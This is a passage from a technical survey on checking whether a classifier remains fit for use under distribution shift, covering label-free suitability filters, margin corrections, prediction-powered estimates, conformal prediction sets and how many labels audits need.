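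False clearance averaged below 5% in every row, although the interval for the shifted cell images reaches almost 12%. An average below 5% is also weaker than the theoretical limit, which has to hold for every unsuitable model, including one that narrowly misses the margin. The average includes many folds on which accuracy had collapsed, and almost any test would have failed the model there.

For the satellite images, Pouget and colleagues therefore also sorted the runs by the true difference in accuracy. There were 28,980 runs in total, with 210 per fold for each of three models across 46 folds. In about 8,400 of them, the model was more than three percentage points worse on the user data, and the filter never returned SUITABLE. When the loss was smaller, it wrongly returned SUITABLE a few times. When the model was up to three points better on the user data, the filter often returned INCONCLUSIVE.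 It returned SUITABLE more than 80% of the time when the gain exceeded three points, and every time when the gain exceeded six.

This is good evidence that the estimates follow accuracy on these images, but it is weaker than it appears from the number of runs, because the 210 runs for one model and one fold use the same user images and answers and differ only in the source data. The 8,400 runs with a large loss therefore amount to roughly 40 combinations of model and fold. Even if these were fully independent, 40 cases without a false clearance would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

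### How much of a loss reaches the estimate

All these runs used the uncorrected margin, m′ = m. Pouget and colleagues explain that a labelled sample from the user may not be available, and that even when it is, nobody can be sure it represents the target. These are fair reasons for wanting to know how the filter performs uncorrected, but the results do not test the correction, which is the part of the method meant to replace the missing guarantee.

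The correction would have had something to correct. In an analysis of 6,300 runs, Pouget and colleagues found that the estimator often overestimated accuracy on the user data. To see why the filter did well all the same, subtract the average estimate on the user data from that on the test data:

estimated drop = true drop − (Δ_user − Δ_test).

If the estimator overestimates accuracy by more on the user data than on the test data, the estimated drop is too small by the difference. If this difference grows by one point for every point of accuracy lost, the estimated drop stays at zero however bad the model becomes, and the filter cannot detect the loss. This happens when buildings change use but look the same. On the satellite images, the error also grew, but more slowly than accuracy fell, so the estimated drop still included part of each loss.

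A margin of zero makes such errors look more harmless than they are. Suppose that half of every loss reaches the estimate. A drop of ten points then appears as five, which is still a drop, and a test with a margin of zero fails the model as it should. The test only has to get the direction of the change right. With a margin of five points it also has to get the size right, and a true drop of nine points, which appears as 4.5, is now within the margin. The real accuracies of the satellite model show how much this could matter. From 2012 to 2016 it lost 6.9 points, which would appear as about 3.5, so with samples as large as these the filter would usually clear the model. The loss of 13.8 points by 2017 would appear as 6.9, and the model would fail, a year late. (The fraction of one half is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

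More data does not help here either. The test should clear a model that is exactly at the limit of what the user accepts only 5% of the time. If the estimator has just one point of excess overestimation, the uncorrected test clears such a model about 29% of the time with the 3,000 test images and 1,000 user images of the earlier example, and about 97% of the time with ten times as many of both. The rate rises because the allowance for chance, which had covered part of the error, shrinks as the samples grow.

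A correction can go out of date even if the estimator hasn't changed. Suppose again that the estimate shows only half of any drop in accuracy, and that the margin is five points. A labelled check when accuracy has dropped by two points finds one point of excess overestimation, so the margin is reduced to four points. If the true drop later grows to seven points, the estimate shows a drop of 3.5 points, which is within the corrected margin and passes. The correction was exact when the check was made, but it became too small because the estimate's error grew with the loss.

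Someone could test the correction on these datasets without collecting new data, since the hidden labels exist. They could reveal the labels of, say, 200 images in each shifted fold, compute Δ_user from them, run the filter with the corrected margin on the other images, and count the false clearances. Taking the 200 images from an earlier year than the rest would show how quickly the correction becomes less accurate.

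### Suitability for reward models

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that may decline to answer when unsure (selective prediction), still lists label-free filters of this kind as future work.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, borrow the idea of suitability within a margin to test reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use these scores in place of human judgements when they train the chatbot. The test set consists of questions, each with two answers, one of which people judged better. The model's confidence in a pair of answers is σ(r_better − r_worse), where the r's are its two scores and σ is the same function as in the correctness estimator. Zang and colleagues alter the test set in ten ways that imitate real use, such as adding typing errors to the question or changing the format of the answers. They call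 the model suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than m.

This removes the difficulty that the corrected margin is meant to solve. The altered pairs keep their labels, assuming a typing error does not turn the better answer into the worse one, so the auditor can measure the loss of confidence directly. The test can also compare each altered pair with its original. The difference in confidence between them usually varies much less than the confidence itself, so the test needs fewer examples to detect small losses. However, the audit covers only the changes that someone thought of and could simulate.

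The burden of proof also differs. The suitability filter treats the model as unsuitable until the data show otherwise, whereas Zang and colleagues assume that the alteration does no harm and reject suitability only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than the margin. Their test will seldom find a significant loss with few examples, so a model is more likely to pass if the audit is small.

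The margin m also means different things in the definition and the test. The definition compares m with the drop in average confidence, while the decision rule compares it with Cohen's d, which is that drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If confidence falls by 0.02 on average, d is 0.4 when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 0.1 when it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, a significant loss would count against the model only when the standard deviation is 0.05, although the average loss is the same in both cases. To limit the average loss itself, a user would have to divide that limit by the standard deviation, which gives a different threshold for d for each kind of alteration.

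## How many labelled examples does a quality check need?

The correction estimated from labelled target images has sampling error, which Pouget and colleagues leave out of the formula for m′. With n labelled images, the standard error of Δ_user is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences p(x_i) − c_i.

The examples below assume s = 0.45, which is plausible for the satellite model. At 60% accuracy, s is 0.49 for an estimator that gives every image the same probability, and 0.42 for a calibrated estimator whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25. In the earlier example, with 3,000 test images, 1,000 user images and a margin of five points, a model exactly at the limit of what the user accepts should pass 5% of the time. If the owner measures Δ_user on 100 labelled images, it passes about 37% of the time. With 1,000 labels, it still passes about 21% of the time.

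A cautious owner can subtract an allowance for this error from the margin:

m′_safe = m + Δ_test − Δ_user − 1.645 · s/√n.

An average of many cases misses its true value by more than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction about 5% of the time, so the safe margin is too generous in about 5% of checks (ignoring the smaller error in Δ_test). The Welch test adds another 5%, so the risk of false clearance is at most about 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the owner can allow 2.5% for each, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96.

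The last column of the table gives the chance that a model passes if it has lost no accuracy at all:

| Labels | Allowance | Left of a five-point margin | Chance that an unchanged model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 points | −2.4 points | 20% |
| 220 | 5.0 points | 0 | 32% |
| 500 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points | 53% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 2.7 points | 73% |
| 5,500 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | 97% |

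So 100 labels are too few for a five-point margin, since the allowance alone is larger than the margin. More accurate models need fewer labels. If a model is right 90% of the time, s is at most about 0.3 for any estimator that does no worse than a constant, and the allowance at 100 labels falls to 4.9 points. Very rare failures need a different calculation.

### The correction as a measurement of accuracy

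An owner with 1,000 labelled target images could also forget the estimator and count the right answers. To compare the two approaches, take the average estimate on N unlabelled target images x̃_j and subtract the bias measured on the n labelled ones. The result is an estimate of the accuracy on the target:

Â = (1/N) Σ p(x̃_j) − (1/n) Σ [p(x_i) − c_i].

Rearranging the terms gives

Â = (1/n) Σ c_i + [(1/N) Σ p(x̃_j) − (1/n) Σ p(x_i)].

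The first term is the share of right answers among the labelled images. The bracket adjusts for chance differences between the labelled and unlabelled images. If the labelled images have an average estimate of 0.63 and the unlabelled ones 0.60, the labelled images were probably a little easier, and the formula lowers the measured accuracy by three percentage points.

This is the prediction-powered estimator of Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for repeated checks. That paper's version estimates the average loss and multiplies both averages in the bracket by a weight η. It equals 1 − Â when η = 1, the loss is 1 for each wrong answer, and the predicted loss is 1 − p(x).

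Zhang and colleagues compute the predicted loss from synthetic labels supplied by a second model, and they allow the deployed model itself to supply them. That would be useless here because the deployed model always agrees with its own labels, so every predicted loss would be zero, leaving only the count of right answers. Using the correctness estimator's probabilities avoids this problem.

If both samples are random draws from the target, the bracket is zero on average, so Â is correct on average however bad the estimator is. The quality of the estimator affects only the variance:

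Var(Â) = s²/n + σ_p²/N,

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the estimates. Counting right answers has the variance A(1 − A)/n, where A is the accuracy. Writing out s² shows that Â has the smaller variance when

Cov(p, c)/σ_p² > (1 + n/N)/2.

The left side is the slope of the straight line that best predicts correctness from the estimate. When unlabelled images far outnumber labelled ones, this slope has to exceed about one half, which means that the share of right answers has to rise by more than about five points when the estimate rises by ten. A constant error doesn't change the slope, so an estimator that is eight points too high everywhere meets this condition as easily as a calibrated one.

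The saving is modest for the satellite model. With 60% accuracy, 200 labelled images and 10,000 unlabelled ones, counting has a standard error of 3.5 points. An estimator with slope 1 and σ_p = 0.25 reduces this to 3.0 points, which counting alone would need about 270 labels to match. If the shift has left the estimates unrelated to correctness, the slope is zero and the standard error rises to 3.9 points, which is worse than counting alone.

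The weight η protects against this. Its best value is the slope divided by 1 + n/N, which makes Â at least as precise as counting. However, the owner has to take the slope from earlier checks, because Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased only if η does not depend on the current data. A better predictor reduces the number of labels needed. With plenty of unlabelled data and the best weight, n labels give the same precision as counting with n/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and correctness. If a stronger second model reached ρ = 0.8, 200 labels would give the same precision as counting with about 550.

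The variance also gives a confidence interval, which the margin correction lacks. Suppose the average estimate on 10,000 unlabelled images is 0.60 and 200 labelled images give Δ_user = 0.04, with s = 0.45. Then Â is 0.56, and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.62. With a source accuracy of 0.62 and a five-point margin, the limit is 0.57. This lies inside the interval, so 200 labels are too few to determine whether the model is fit for use. With 1,000 labels the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.59, which still includes the limit.

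An owner can use a single test by dividing Â − A_test + m by its standard error, where A_test is the accuracy measured on the test data. The squared standard error is s²/n + σ_p²/N + A_test(1 − A_test)/n_test. This test limits false clearance to 5% and is less wasteful than adding two allowances, because the errors they cover seldom both reach their limits in the same check. In the example behind the table, an unchanged model passes this test 28% of the time with 100 labels and 85% with 1,000.

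### Which cases get labels?

Every figure so far depends on the labelled cases being a random sample of the target. If they are not, the resulting error does not shrink as the sample grows, and the confidence interval does not account for it.

The satellite images show how large this error can be. The model of Pouget and colleagues was right on 48.6% of the images from 2017, but on 59.5% of the 1,747 that came from Asia. An owner whose annotators know Asian cities best might label only the Asian images, and would then report that the model is right 59.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points, when its accuracy on all the 2017 images is almost eleven points lower.

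Results from one year do not carry over to the next either. In 2016 the model did better in Europe (58.4%) than in Asia (53.6%), but in 2017 it did worse in Europe (46.6%) than in Asia.

The owner can apply a margin correction from one user or month to another if the estimator's error is the same in both, even if accuracy differs. That assumption is doubtful for the satellite images, where the overestimation grew as accuracy fell.

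Choosing images because they are convenient to label can also bias a sample within one month. Suppose half of the target images are hazy, and the estimator is ten points too high on these and correct on the clear ones, so δ_target is 0.05. If annotators label three clear images for every hazy one, the expected value of Δ_user is only 0.025. An owner who knows these rates can correct the average by counting each hazy image three times, but nobody knows the rates for volunteered samples.

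The safest procedure is to draw cases at random from the log of current inputs, by a rule fixed in advance, and to label every case drawn. Skipping the difficult ones leaves the model's accuracy uncertain. Suppose annotators give up on 20 of 200 images and the model is right on 108 of the other 180. The measured accuracy is 60%, but the accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, a range twice as wide as a five-point margin.

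Repeated sites affect labelled samples too. If 200 images show 20 sites, ten images each, and the correlation between errors at the same site is 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as with 200 independent images. The sample then contains about as much information as 54 independent images.

Pouget and colleagues assume that model owners and users supply representative data in good faith, arguing that a user wants to find a model that works. This argument is weaker for auditable service agreements, where they also suggest using the filter, because a provider who is paid only if the model passes has a reason to prefer easy cases. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore draw the sample.

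### Guarantees for every class

The labels counted so far are used to estimate one average over the whole target. Prediction sets with 90% coverage in each class need labels from every class. Han and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a threshold for each class. They use low scores to mean a good fit, so a prediction set contains each label whose score is at or below the threshold for that class.

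For each of the K classes, the auditor collects m target cases that truly belong to it and sorts the scores of their true label. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(Binomial(m, 0.9) ≥ k) ≤ γ/(2K).

Here γ is the permitted risk, for example 5%, that any class falls below 90%. The rule works because the threshold is too low only if at least k of the m scores lie below the true 90% point, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that. Dividing by K makes the guarantee hold for all classes at once. The factor of 2 reserves half the risk for a second guarantee, that the thresholds are not much too high.

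With few labels, even the largest score may be too low. The algorithm then sets the threshold to infinity and puts the label into every set, which is safe and useless. All m scores lie below the 90% point with probability 0.9^m, so a finite threshold requires

m ≥ ln(γ/(2K)) / ln 0.9.

For γ = 5%, this gives:

| Classes | Labels per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
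| 100 | 79 | 7,900 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |

Ordinary conformal prediction, applied to each class separately, needs at least nine labels per class to give a finite threshold at 90% coverage. Its guarantee is weaker because the 90% coverage is an average over the samples the auditor might have drawn. With nine labels, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and it falls below the true 90th percentile with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. Among 60 classes, about 23 would have less than 90% coverage.

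The minimum only makes the thresholds finite, and the sets may still be large. Han and colleagues tested this by applying their 60-class action-recognition model to people it had not seen in training. With 79 labels per class, the audited sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-wise thresholds on the same target labels. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.25 times as large.

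Target labels did not always help the ordinary method either. With 19 labelled target examples per class (1,140 in total), its coverage of the weakest tenth of classes averaged 75.7%, and its prediction sets averaged seven labels. Class-wise thresholds set on source data did better, with 79.3% coverage and 4.6 labels per set. Thresholds set on target data overtook them at about 42 examples per class.

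Han and colleagues prove that setting thresholds for K classes to within ε requires a total number of labels that grows like K · ε⁻² · log K, so halving the permitted error quadruples the labels needed. Their proof of this lower bound uses a set of problems in which the classes form pairs. The two classes in each pair have slightly different thresholds, and the method is not told which is higher. To get every threshold right, it must identify the higher one in all K/2 pairs. The chance of a mistake on each pair must therefore shrink as the number of pairs grows, which adds the factor log K.

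The rate leaves out constants that matter in practice. Suppose coverage should be between 90% and 95% in every class. A rough calculation with the normal approximation gives about 850 labels per class for 10 classes (8,500 in total) and 1,300 per class for 100 classes (130,000 in total).

All these counts apply only if the auditor can order a fixed number of cases from each class, but nobody knows the class of a case before labelling it. If labels come from a random stream, the number needed depends on the rarest class. If the rarest of ten classes makes up 1% of the stream, 12,800 labels are sufficient to give every class a finite threshold, according to a formula by Han and colleagues, compared with 570 if the auditor can choose how many cases come from each class. In a simulation with 345 classes, they drew 31,395 labels from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent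 as the rarest, and on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

### Using labels to find the failures

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, divide the target by how likely the model is to be right instead of by true class. They split the labelled target data at random into two halves. On the first half, they mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong and train an audit model to predict these marks. The audit model is a correctness estimator trained on target data, and its signals include the inputs and their distance from the old training data. They use the second half to set the thresholds of the prediction sets.

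One variant uses the audit model to correct the main model's probabilities, giving the main model's answer the audited probability of being right and dividing the rest among the other classes. Standard conformal prediction on the second half then gives 90% coverage on average over the target. Another variant keeps the main model's scores unchanged and sorts cases into ten overlapping groups, according to whether the audited probability is above or below 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It sets the thresholds so that coverage is at least 90% in each group.

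Zhou and colleagues compared both variants with two simpler ways of using the same labels, on synthetic data with five classes. Standard conformal prediction keeps the old model and uses all the labels for calibration. Retraining uses half of them to train a new model from scratch. The next table shows how often the sets contained the true label on hard cases, where the old model was right at most half the time. The average number of labels per set over all cases is in brackets.

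| Labelled target cases | Standard | Retrained model | Audited groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% (1.2) | 81% (3.8) | 74% (2.2) |
| 1,000 | 45% (1.2) | 68% (2.4) | 90% (1.9) |
| 5,000 | 46% (1.2) | 73% (1.7) | 91% (1.9) |

All three methods had close to 90% coverage overall. The standard method covered about 99% of the easy cases but fewer than half of the hard ones. Extra labels did not change this, because they only made its single threshold more precise. With 200 labels, the retrained model covered the most hard cases, but only by listing almost four of the five classes for nearly every case.

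The description of the synthetic data does not quite fit these results. According to Zhou and colleagues, 10% of the target cases have labels drawn at random from the five classes. The standard method's sets for these hard cases averaged 1.4 labels, so they should cover 28% of them, but the reported figure is 45%. The published averages also imply that about 17% of the cases were hard, not 10%. The comparison between methods still stands because they all used the same data, but the figures themselves may not hold for the shift as described.

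Zhou and colleagues also tested tissue slides, with 90% of the target images from the original hospital and 10% from another. They report the same pattern for 200 to 2,000 labels. The standard method covered too few of the images on which the model was unreliable, and the audited variants covered more of them with sets of similar size.

The guarantee for the ten groups applies to the groups as the audit model defines them. For cases that are truly hard, Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which coverage can fall short of 90% by up to 1.1 times the share of misclassified cases divided by the share of hard ones. If 10% of the target is hard and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases as hard or not hard, the bound guarantees only 68% coverage. Such mistakes are likely with small samples. Of 200 labelled cases, 100 are used to train the audit model, so if 10% of the target is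 hard, the model has about ten hard examples to learn from.

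## How can a margin be set with no target labels at all?

In the corrected margin, m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target, the term δ_target can only be measured with target labels. Without them, the model's owner has to replace δ_target with the largest value it could plausibly take. The unlabelled data are compatible with almost any δ_target, so this value has to come from an assumption about the shift or from experience with earlier ones. The owner also has to decide how large m itself should be, which depends on the consequences of errors.

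### Limiting the size of the shift

The total variation distance, d, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If d = 0.02, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most two percentage points. Here the distributions are over pairs of an input x and its label y.

For each case, the estimator's error p(x) − c, with c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, lies between −1 and 1, and its average is δ. Moving from source to target shifts at most a share d of the probability from some cases to others, and each unit moved can change the error by at most 2. Hence

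|δ_target − δ_source| ≤ 2d, and so m′ ≥ m − 2d.

A distance of 0.02 therefore requires up to four points of margin. The full four points are needed only if 2% of the cases change from right answers that the estimator rated 0 to wrong answers that it rated 1. If the images stay the same and only the labels change, the estimates stay the same too, so at most two points are needed.

Used in this way, the bound makes the filter pointless. Accuracy is the average of c, which lies between 0 and 1, so accuracy can fall by at most d. If the owner can assume d ≤ 0.02, the model has lost at most two points, and with a five-point margin no test is needed. If the owner can only assume d ≤ 0.08, then m′ = 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11. To pass, the average estimate would have to rise by 11 points, but under the same assumption it can rise by at most eight. In general, a limit on d no larger than m makes the test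 unnecessary, and a larger limit means the model can pass only by chance.

The assumption that d ≤ 0.02 is also hard to defend. Any event about only the inputs is also an event about whole cases, so the distance between the inputs alone cannot exceed d. In the earlier example with sports grounds and houses, the share of grassy images fell from 60% to 28%, so d is at least 0.32. For real images, the owner can train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it classifies a share a of fresh images correctly, with half of them from each side, then d is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% implies that d is at least 0.2, and an accuracy clearly above 51% refutes the assumption.

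Unlabelled data can refute a limit in this way but can never confirm one. If the target images in the example of the stable and the changed world are distributed exactly like the source images, the distance between the inputs is zero in both worlds. Yet d is zero in the stable world and at least 0.4 in the changed one, because accuracy there has fallen from 90% to 50%.

A more useful assumption limits only the change in label probabilities for a given input. Let κ be the total variation distance between the old and new label probabilities, averaged over the target inputs. Accuracy is at most κ lower than under a pure covariate shift to the same inputs. If the estimator would stay calibrated on average under that covariate shift, the margin becomes m − κ. With κ = 0.02, three of the five points remain, and the filter can still use them to detect losses due to haze. However, unlabelled data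 cannot even refute a value of κ, since any mix of inputs is compatible with unchanged label probabilities. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates the two kinds of shift in the same way for prediction sets, because a single limit on the joint shift protects against combinations of changes that need not occur.

### Raising the threshold of prediction sets

For prediction sets, the counterpart of a smaller margin is a more generous threshold, which lets more labels in. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much coverage an unadjusted threshold can lose. For independent data,

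loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ w̃_i d_i,

where d_i is the distance between the distribution of the i-th labelled case and that of the new case, and w̃_i is the weight of that labelled case in setting the threshold. With equal weights and a distance of 0.02 throughout, coverage falls from 90% to no less than 86%. (If all the labelled cases come from a single distribution, a direct argument gives 88%. The looser bound also allows for drift among the labelled cases themselves.) The loss is additive, so it weighs more on a demanding target. Sets meant to miss 1% of true labels could miss 5%.

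The weights help against gradual drift. Suppose the distance grows by at most ε with each new case, and each labelled case counts λ times as much as the one after it. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − λ). With ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.99, this bound is two points. But the formula assumes the most recent case's label is known. If labels arrive 500 cases late, the bound rises to about 12 points, and it keeps growing if labels stop arriving.

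Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses only the distance between the scores. The scores may barely change even when the images change a lot, as long as the changes are irrelevant to the prediction. However, this version uses the scores of the true labels, so their distribution on the target is also unknown without target labels.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on the shift and raise the threshold until coverage holds for every distribution within that limit. The limit applies to the scores of the true labels, so it allows for concept shift too. The new threshold is a higher quantile of the source scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, for total variation distance. If a threshold has coverage β on the source, it has at least β − r coverage at distance r. Guaranteeing 90% coverage at a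 distance of 0.02 therefore requires the 92% quantile. A distance of 0.10 would require the 100% quantile, and because the shifted scores could be higher than any seen on the source, the only safe prediction set for a satellite image is all 62 labels.

Cauchois and colleagues avoid this by measuring the shift differently. Their main example, the chi-square divergence, is half the average of (w − 1)² over the source, where w is the frequency of a score in the target divided by its frequency in the source. At divergence ρ, coverage falls from β to no less than

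β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

For 95% coverage at ρ = 0.01, the owner takes the 97.3% quantile. No finite ρ requires the full list of labels, because a finite divergence excludes scores that never occur in the source. (The paper prints this formula next to a divergence without the factor of one half, for which 2ρ should be ρ. The printed version errs on the safe side.)

The method did well in tests with mild shifts. On nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues reweighted the test inputs to create shifts and set ρ to 0.01. On five of the nine, average coverage rose from below the intended 95% to above it. However, they chose 0.01 because it was roughly the median divergence of shifts they had made themselves, a figure that a user in the field does not have. They also tried new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that other researchers had built by following the original procedures as closely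 as they could. Ordinary thresholds covered 88% instead of 95% on the first and 80% instead of 90% on the second. The robust thresholds covered more in both cases with prediction sets that were not much larger, but the new images were meant to resemble the old ones.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the unlabelled target inputs. They assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance. They compute the threshold by treating the model's predicted labels for the target inputs as true labels. This threshold is too low, because the predicted label always has the best score of any label. The resulting sets contain one label or none, so their coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

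They therefore add a fixed slack, τ, to the threshold. With a nominal coverage of 1 − α, the true coverage is then at least

1 − α − L/(1 + τ/2).

L is the model's average hinge loss on the target, a penalty that grows as the true class's raw score falls behind the best competing score. If L = 0.5 and the nominal coverage is 80%, a slack of 2 guarantees 55% coverage, a slack of 8 guarantees 70%, and a slack of 18 guarantees 75%. No finite slack guarantees 80%, and larger slacks may put most of the labels into every prediction set.

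L is unknown without target labels, but one can bound it by the loss on the source plus an allowance for how far the inputs are assumed to have moved. Siahkali and colleagues, however, computed L from labelled target data in their experiment with slack. Coverage improved and the sets grew as the images became more distorted. This illustrates the effect of slack but does not test whether an owner without labels could choose the slack well.

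A second method in the same paper needs no target labels. It uses labelled source data to decide what counts as uncertain, then gives random labels to the inputs on which the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. The table gives coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The intended coverage is 80%.

| Target data | Source threshold | Random labels for uncertain inputs | Threshold from target labels |
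|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes, moderate distortion | 52% (0.9) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| Photographs, 100 classes, mild distortion | 75% (4.5) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
| Newly collected photographs, 10 classes | 66% (0.9) | 92% (2.3) | 80% (1.4) |
| Handwritten digits, strong distortion | 24% (0.4) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

In the first three rows, the sets built without target labels are about 1.6 to 2.6 times as large as they need to be. In the last row they are too small, and nobody could have detected this from the unlabelled data. On distorted ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes and an intended coverage of 90%, the method reached 99% coverage, but its sets contained 508 labels on average.

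When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the nominal level so that both methods covered exactly 80% of the target, the two methods' sets differed in size by at most 0.01 labels. Both methods apply a threshold to the same scores, so the random labels do not in themselves make the sets larger at a given coverage. All of the excess size comes from not knowing the right threshold for the target.

### Learning from earlier domains

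An owner who has used a model in many places or years can measure how far off the correctness estimator was in each. The owner holds out one labelled domain at a time, such as a region or a year, trains the model and the estimator on the others, and then measures Δ on the held-out domain and on fresh data from the training domains. The first Δ minus the second is the excess overestimation that a user in the held-out domain would have faced. A high quantile of these differences, q, is the allowance, so m′ = m − q.

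The number of domains matters more than the number of images. If the next domain is a random draw from the same pool as D earlier ones, its difference exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/(D + 1). The owner therefore needs 19 domains for the largest past difference to be a sufficient margin in 95% of cases. With 99 domains, the fifth-largest is sufficient. If a single region accounts for most of the images, or if neighbouring years look alike, the effective number of domains is smaller than the count.

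Holding out a domain means retraining without it, which can take a lot of compute, and the retrained models differ slightly from the model in use. Measuring Δ on domains the model saw in training avoids the retraining, but the estimates are likely to be too favourable.

Past domains give a guaranteed margin only for new mixtures of those same domains. The δ of a mixture is the weighted average of the δs of its parts, so if the estimator is at most four points too high in every past domain, it is at most four points too high on any mixture of them. The guarantee no longer holds once something changes within a domain, which can happen soon, as it did with the satellite images. Relative to 2012, the model of Pouget and colleagues had lost 2.1 points of accuracy on the images from 2013 and nothing on those from 2014. The loss then reached a new high in each of the next three years, so an allowance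 based on the worst past year would have been too small each time. These are losses of accuracy, not values of Δ, but the overestimation grew with them.

Cauchois and colleagues use a related idea to choose ρ when there are no separate domains. They sort the labelled source cases along a random direction in input space and find the stretch with the worst coverage, among those that contain at least a given share of the cases (a third in their synthetic tests). They repeat this for many directions and raise the threshold until the worst stretch has sufficient coverage in most of them. They reason that future data may well shift as much as the present data vary. This protects against a target that resembles a difficult part of the source, and the threshold also implies a value of ρ that covers other shifts of the same size. The choice is still a heuristic, as they acknowledge, because the variation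 within a sample from 2012 does not limit how far the data can shift by 2017.

### How much harm is acceptable?

Choosing m, the loss that the user accepts, is separate from setting the allowance for error discussed so far. Medicine has more experience with this choice. In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug can be assumed to have in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it can never exceed M1.

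Suppose an established drug lowered the death rate by eight percentage points in earlier trials, with a 95% confidence interval from five to eleven. A cautious analyst sets M1 at five points, the lower end, because a new drug five points worse than the old one might be no better than a placebo. Doctors may insist that the new drug keep at least half of this five-point effect, which makes M2 2.5 points. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for how much worse it is than the old one lies entirely below 2.5 points.

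M1 depends on data and M2 on clinical judgement. M1 also assumes that the old drug works as well in today's patients as it did in the earlier trials, which the trial cannot check without a placebo group. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and analysts who doubt it can reduce M1. An owner who assumes that calibration carries over to the target similarly cannot check that assumption without target labels.

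For a classifier, this reasoning starts from what people would do without the model. If an older map gives the right land use for 50% of sites and the model does so for 62%, the model's advantage is 12 percentage points. A user who wants to keep at least half of that advantage can accept a loss of up to six points. Pouget and colleagues let the user choose the margin m, and they don't base the zero margin in their main experiments on this kind of reasoning.

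A margin in points of accuracy can also hide serious harm, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Among 1,000 tissue slides, 100 of which show a tumour, a loss of three points means 30 more errors. These could all be false alarms, affecting about 3% of the healthy slides, or all be missed tumours, affecting another 30% of the patients who need treatment. When one type of error does much more harm than the other, the user needs a separate margin for each.

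The corrected margin m′ combines the accepted harm m with the allowance for error, so an owner who records only m′ cannot separate the two later. An m′ of two points may mean that the user tolerates a loss of two, with no allowance for error, or that the user tolerates five and the estimator may be three points too optimistic. If better evidence later reduces the possible error to one point, m′ should rise to four in the second case and stay at two in the first. A more dangerous mistake is to increase m because the estimator is uncertain, when that uncertainty should only reduce m′. An owner who is tired of inconclusive results may widen m from five points to eight "because the estimates are noisy". The test then passes more often, but only because it accepts a greater loss, which nobody has justified.

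### The cost of caution

Each allowance for error also makes the filter fail some models that are still good. The next table shows how often the filter would clear a model that has lost no accuracy, when the estimator is as accurate on the target as on the source. The margin is five points, and the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.25, as in the earlier examples.

| Allowance for error | Margin left | Cleared with 3,000 test and 1,000 user images | Cleared with ten times as many |
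|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 points | 3 points | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 2 points | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 4 points | 1 point | 29% | 97% |
| 5 points | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 points | −1 point | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

If the allowance is smaller than the margin, more unlabelled images make up for the reduction in the margin. Once the allowance equals the full margin, more images no longer help, and if it exceeds the margin, they make a clearance even less likely. The result is then almost always INCONCLUSIVE, whether the model is good or bad.

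An owner can compare this with the allowance needed when some target data is labelled. In the earlier calculation for the satellite model, that allowance was 3.3 points with 500 randomly chosen labels. An assumption about the shift that adds four points therefore requires a larger margin than 500 labels would, and it only limits the error, which the labels would also measure.

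## Which changes in the data can checks without labels detect?

A margin set without target labels depends on an assumption about the shift, so the model's owner needs a warning when that assumption may have failed. Many label-free checks provide this warning, some by testing whether the data have changed and others by estimating whether the model has got worse.

The data and the model's accuracy can change independently. Suppose the share of satellite images taken in winter rises from 20% to 40%, and the model is right on 62% of images in every season. The data have changed a great deal, but accuracy is still 62%. In the earlier example of malls becoming warehouses, accuracy changes even though the images barely do. The owner cares about harmful shifts, which are changes that raise the model's error by more than a stated tolerance.

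### Testing for any change

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. It computes a summary of a source sample and a target sample, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. BBSD compares the model's output probabilities on the two samples. CTST trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and checks whether it does better than guessing on examples it was not trained on. MMD-D measures the distance between the samples with a similarity function that a neural network learns.

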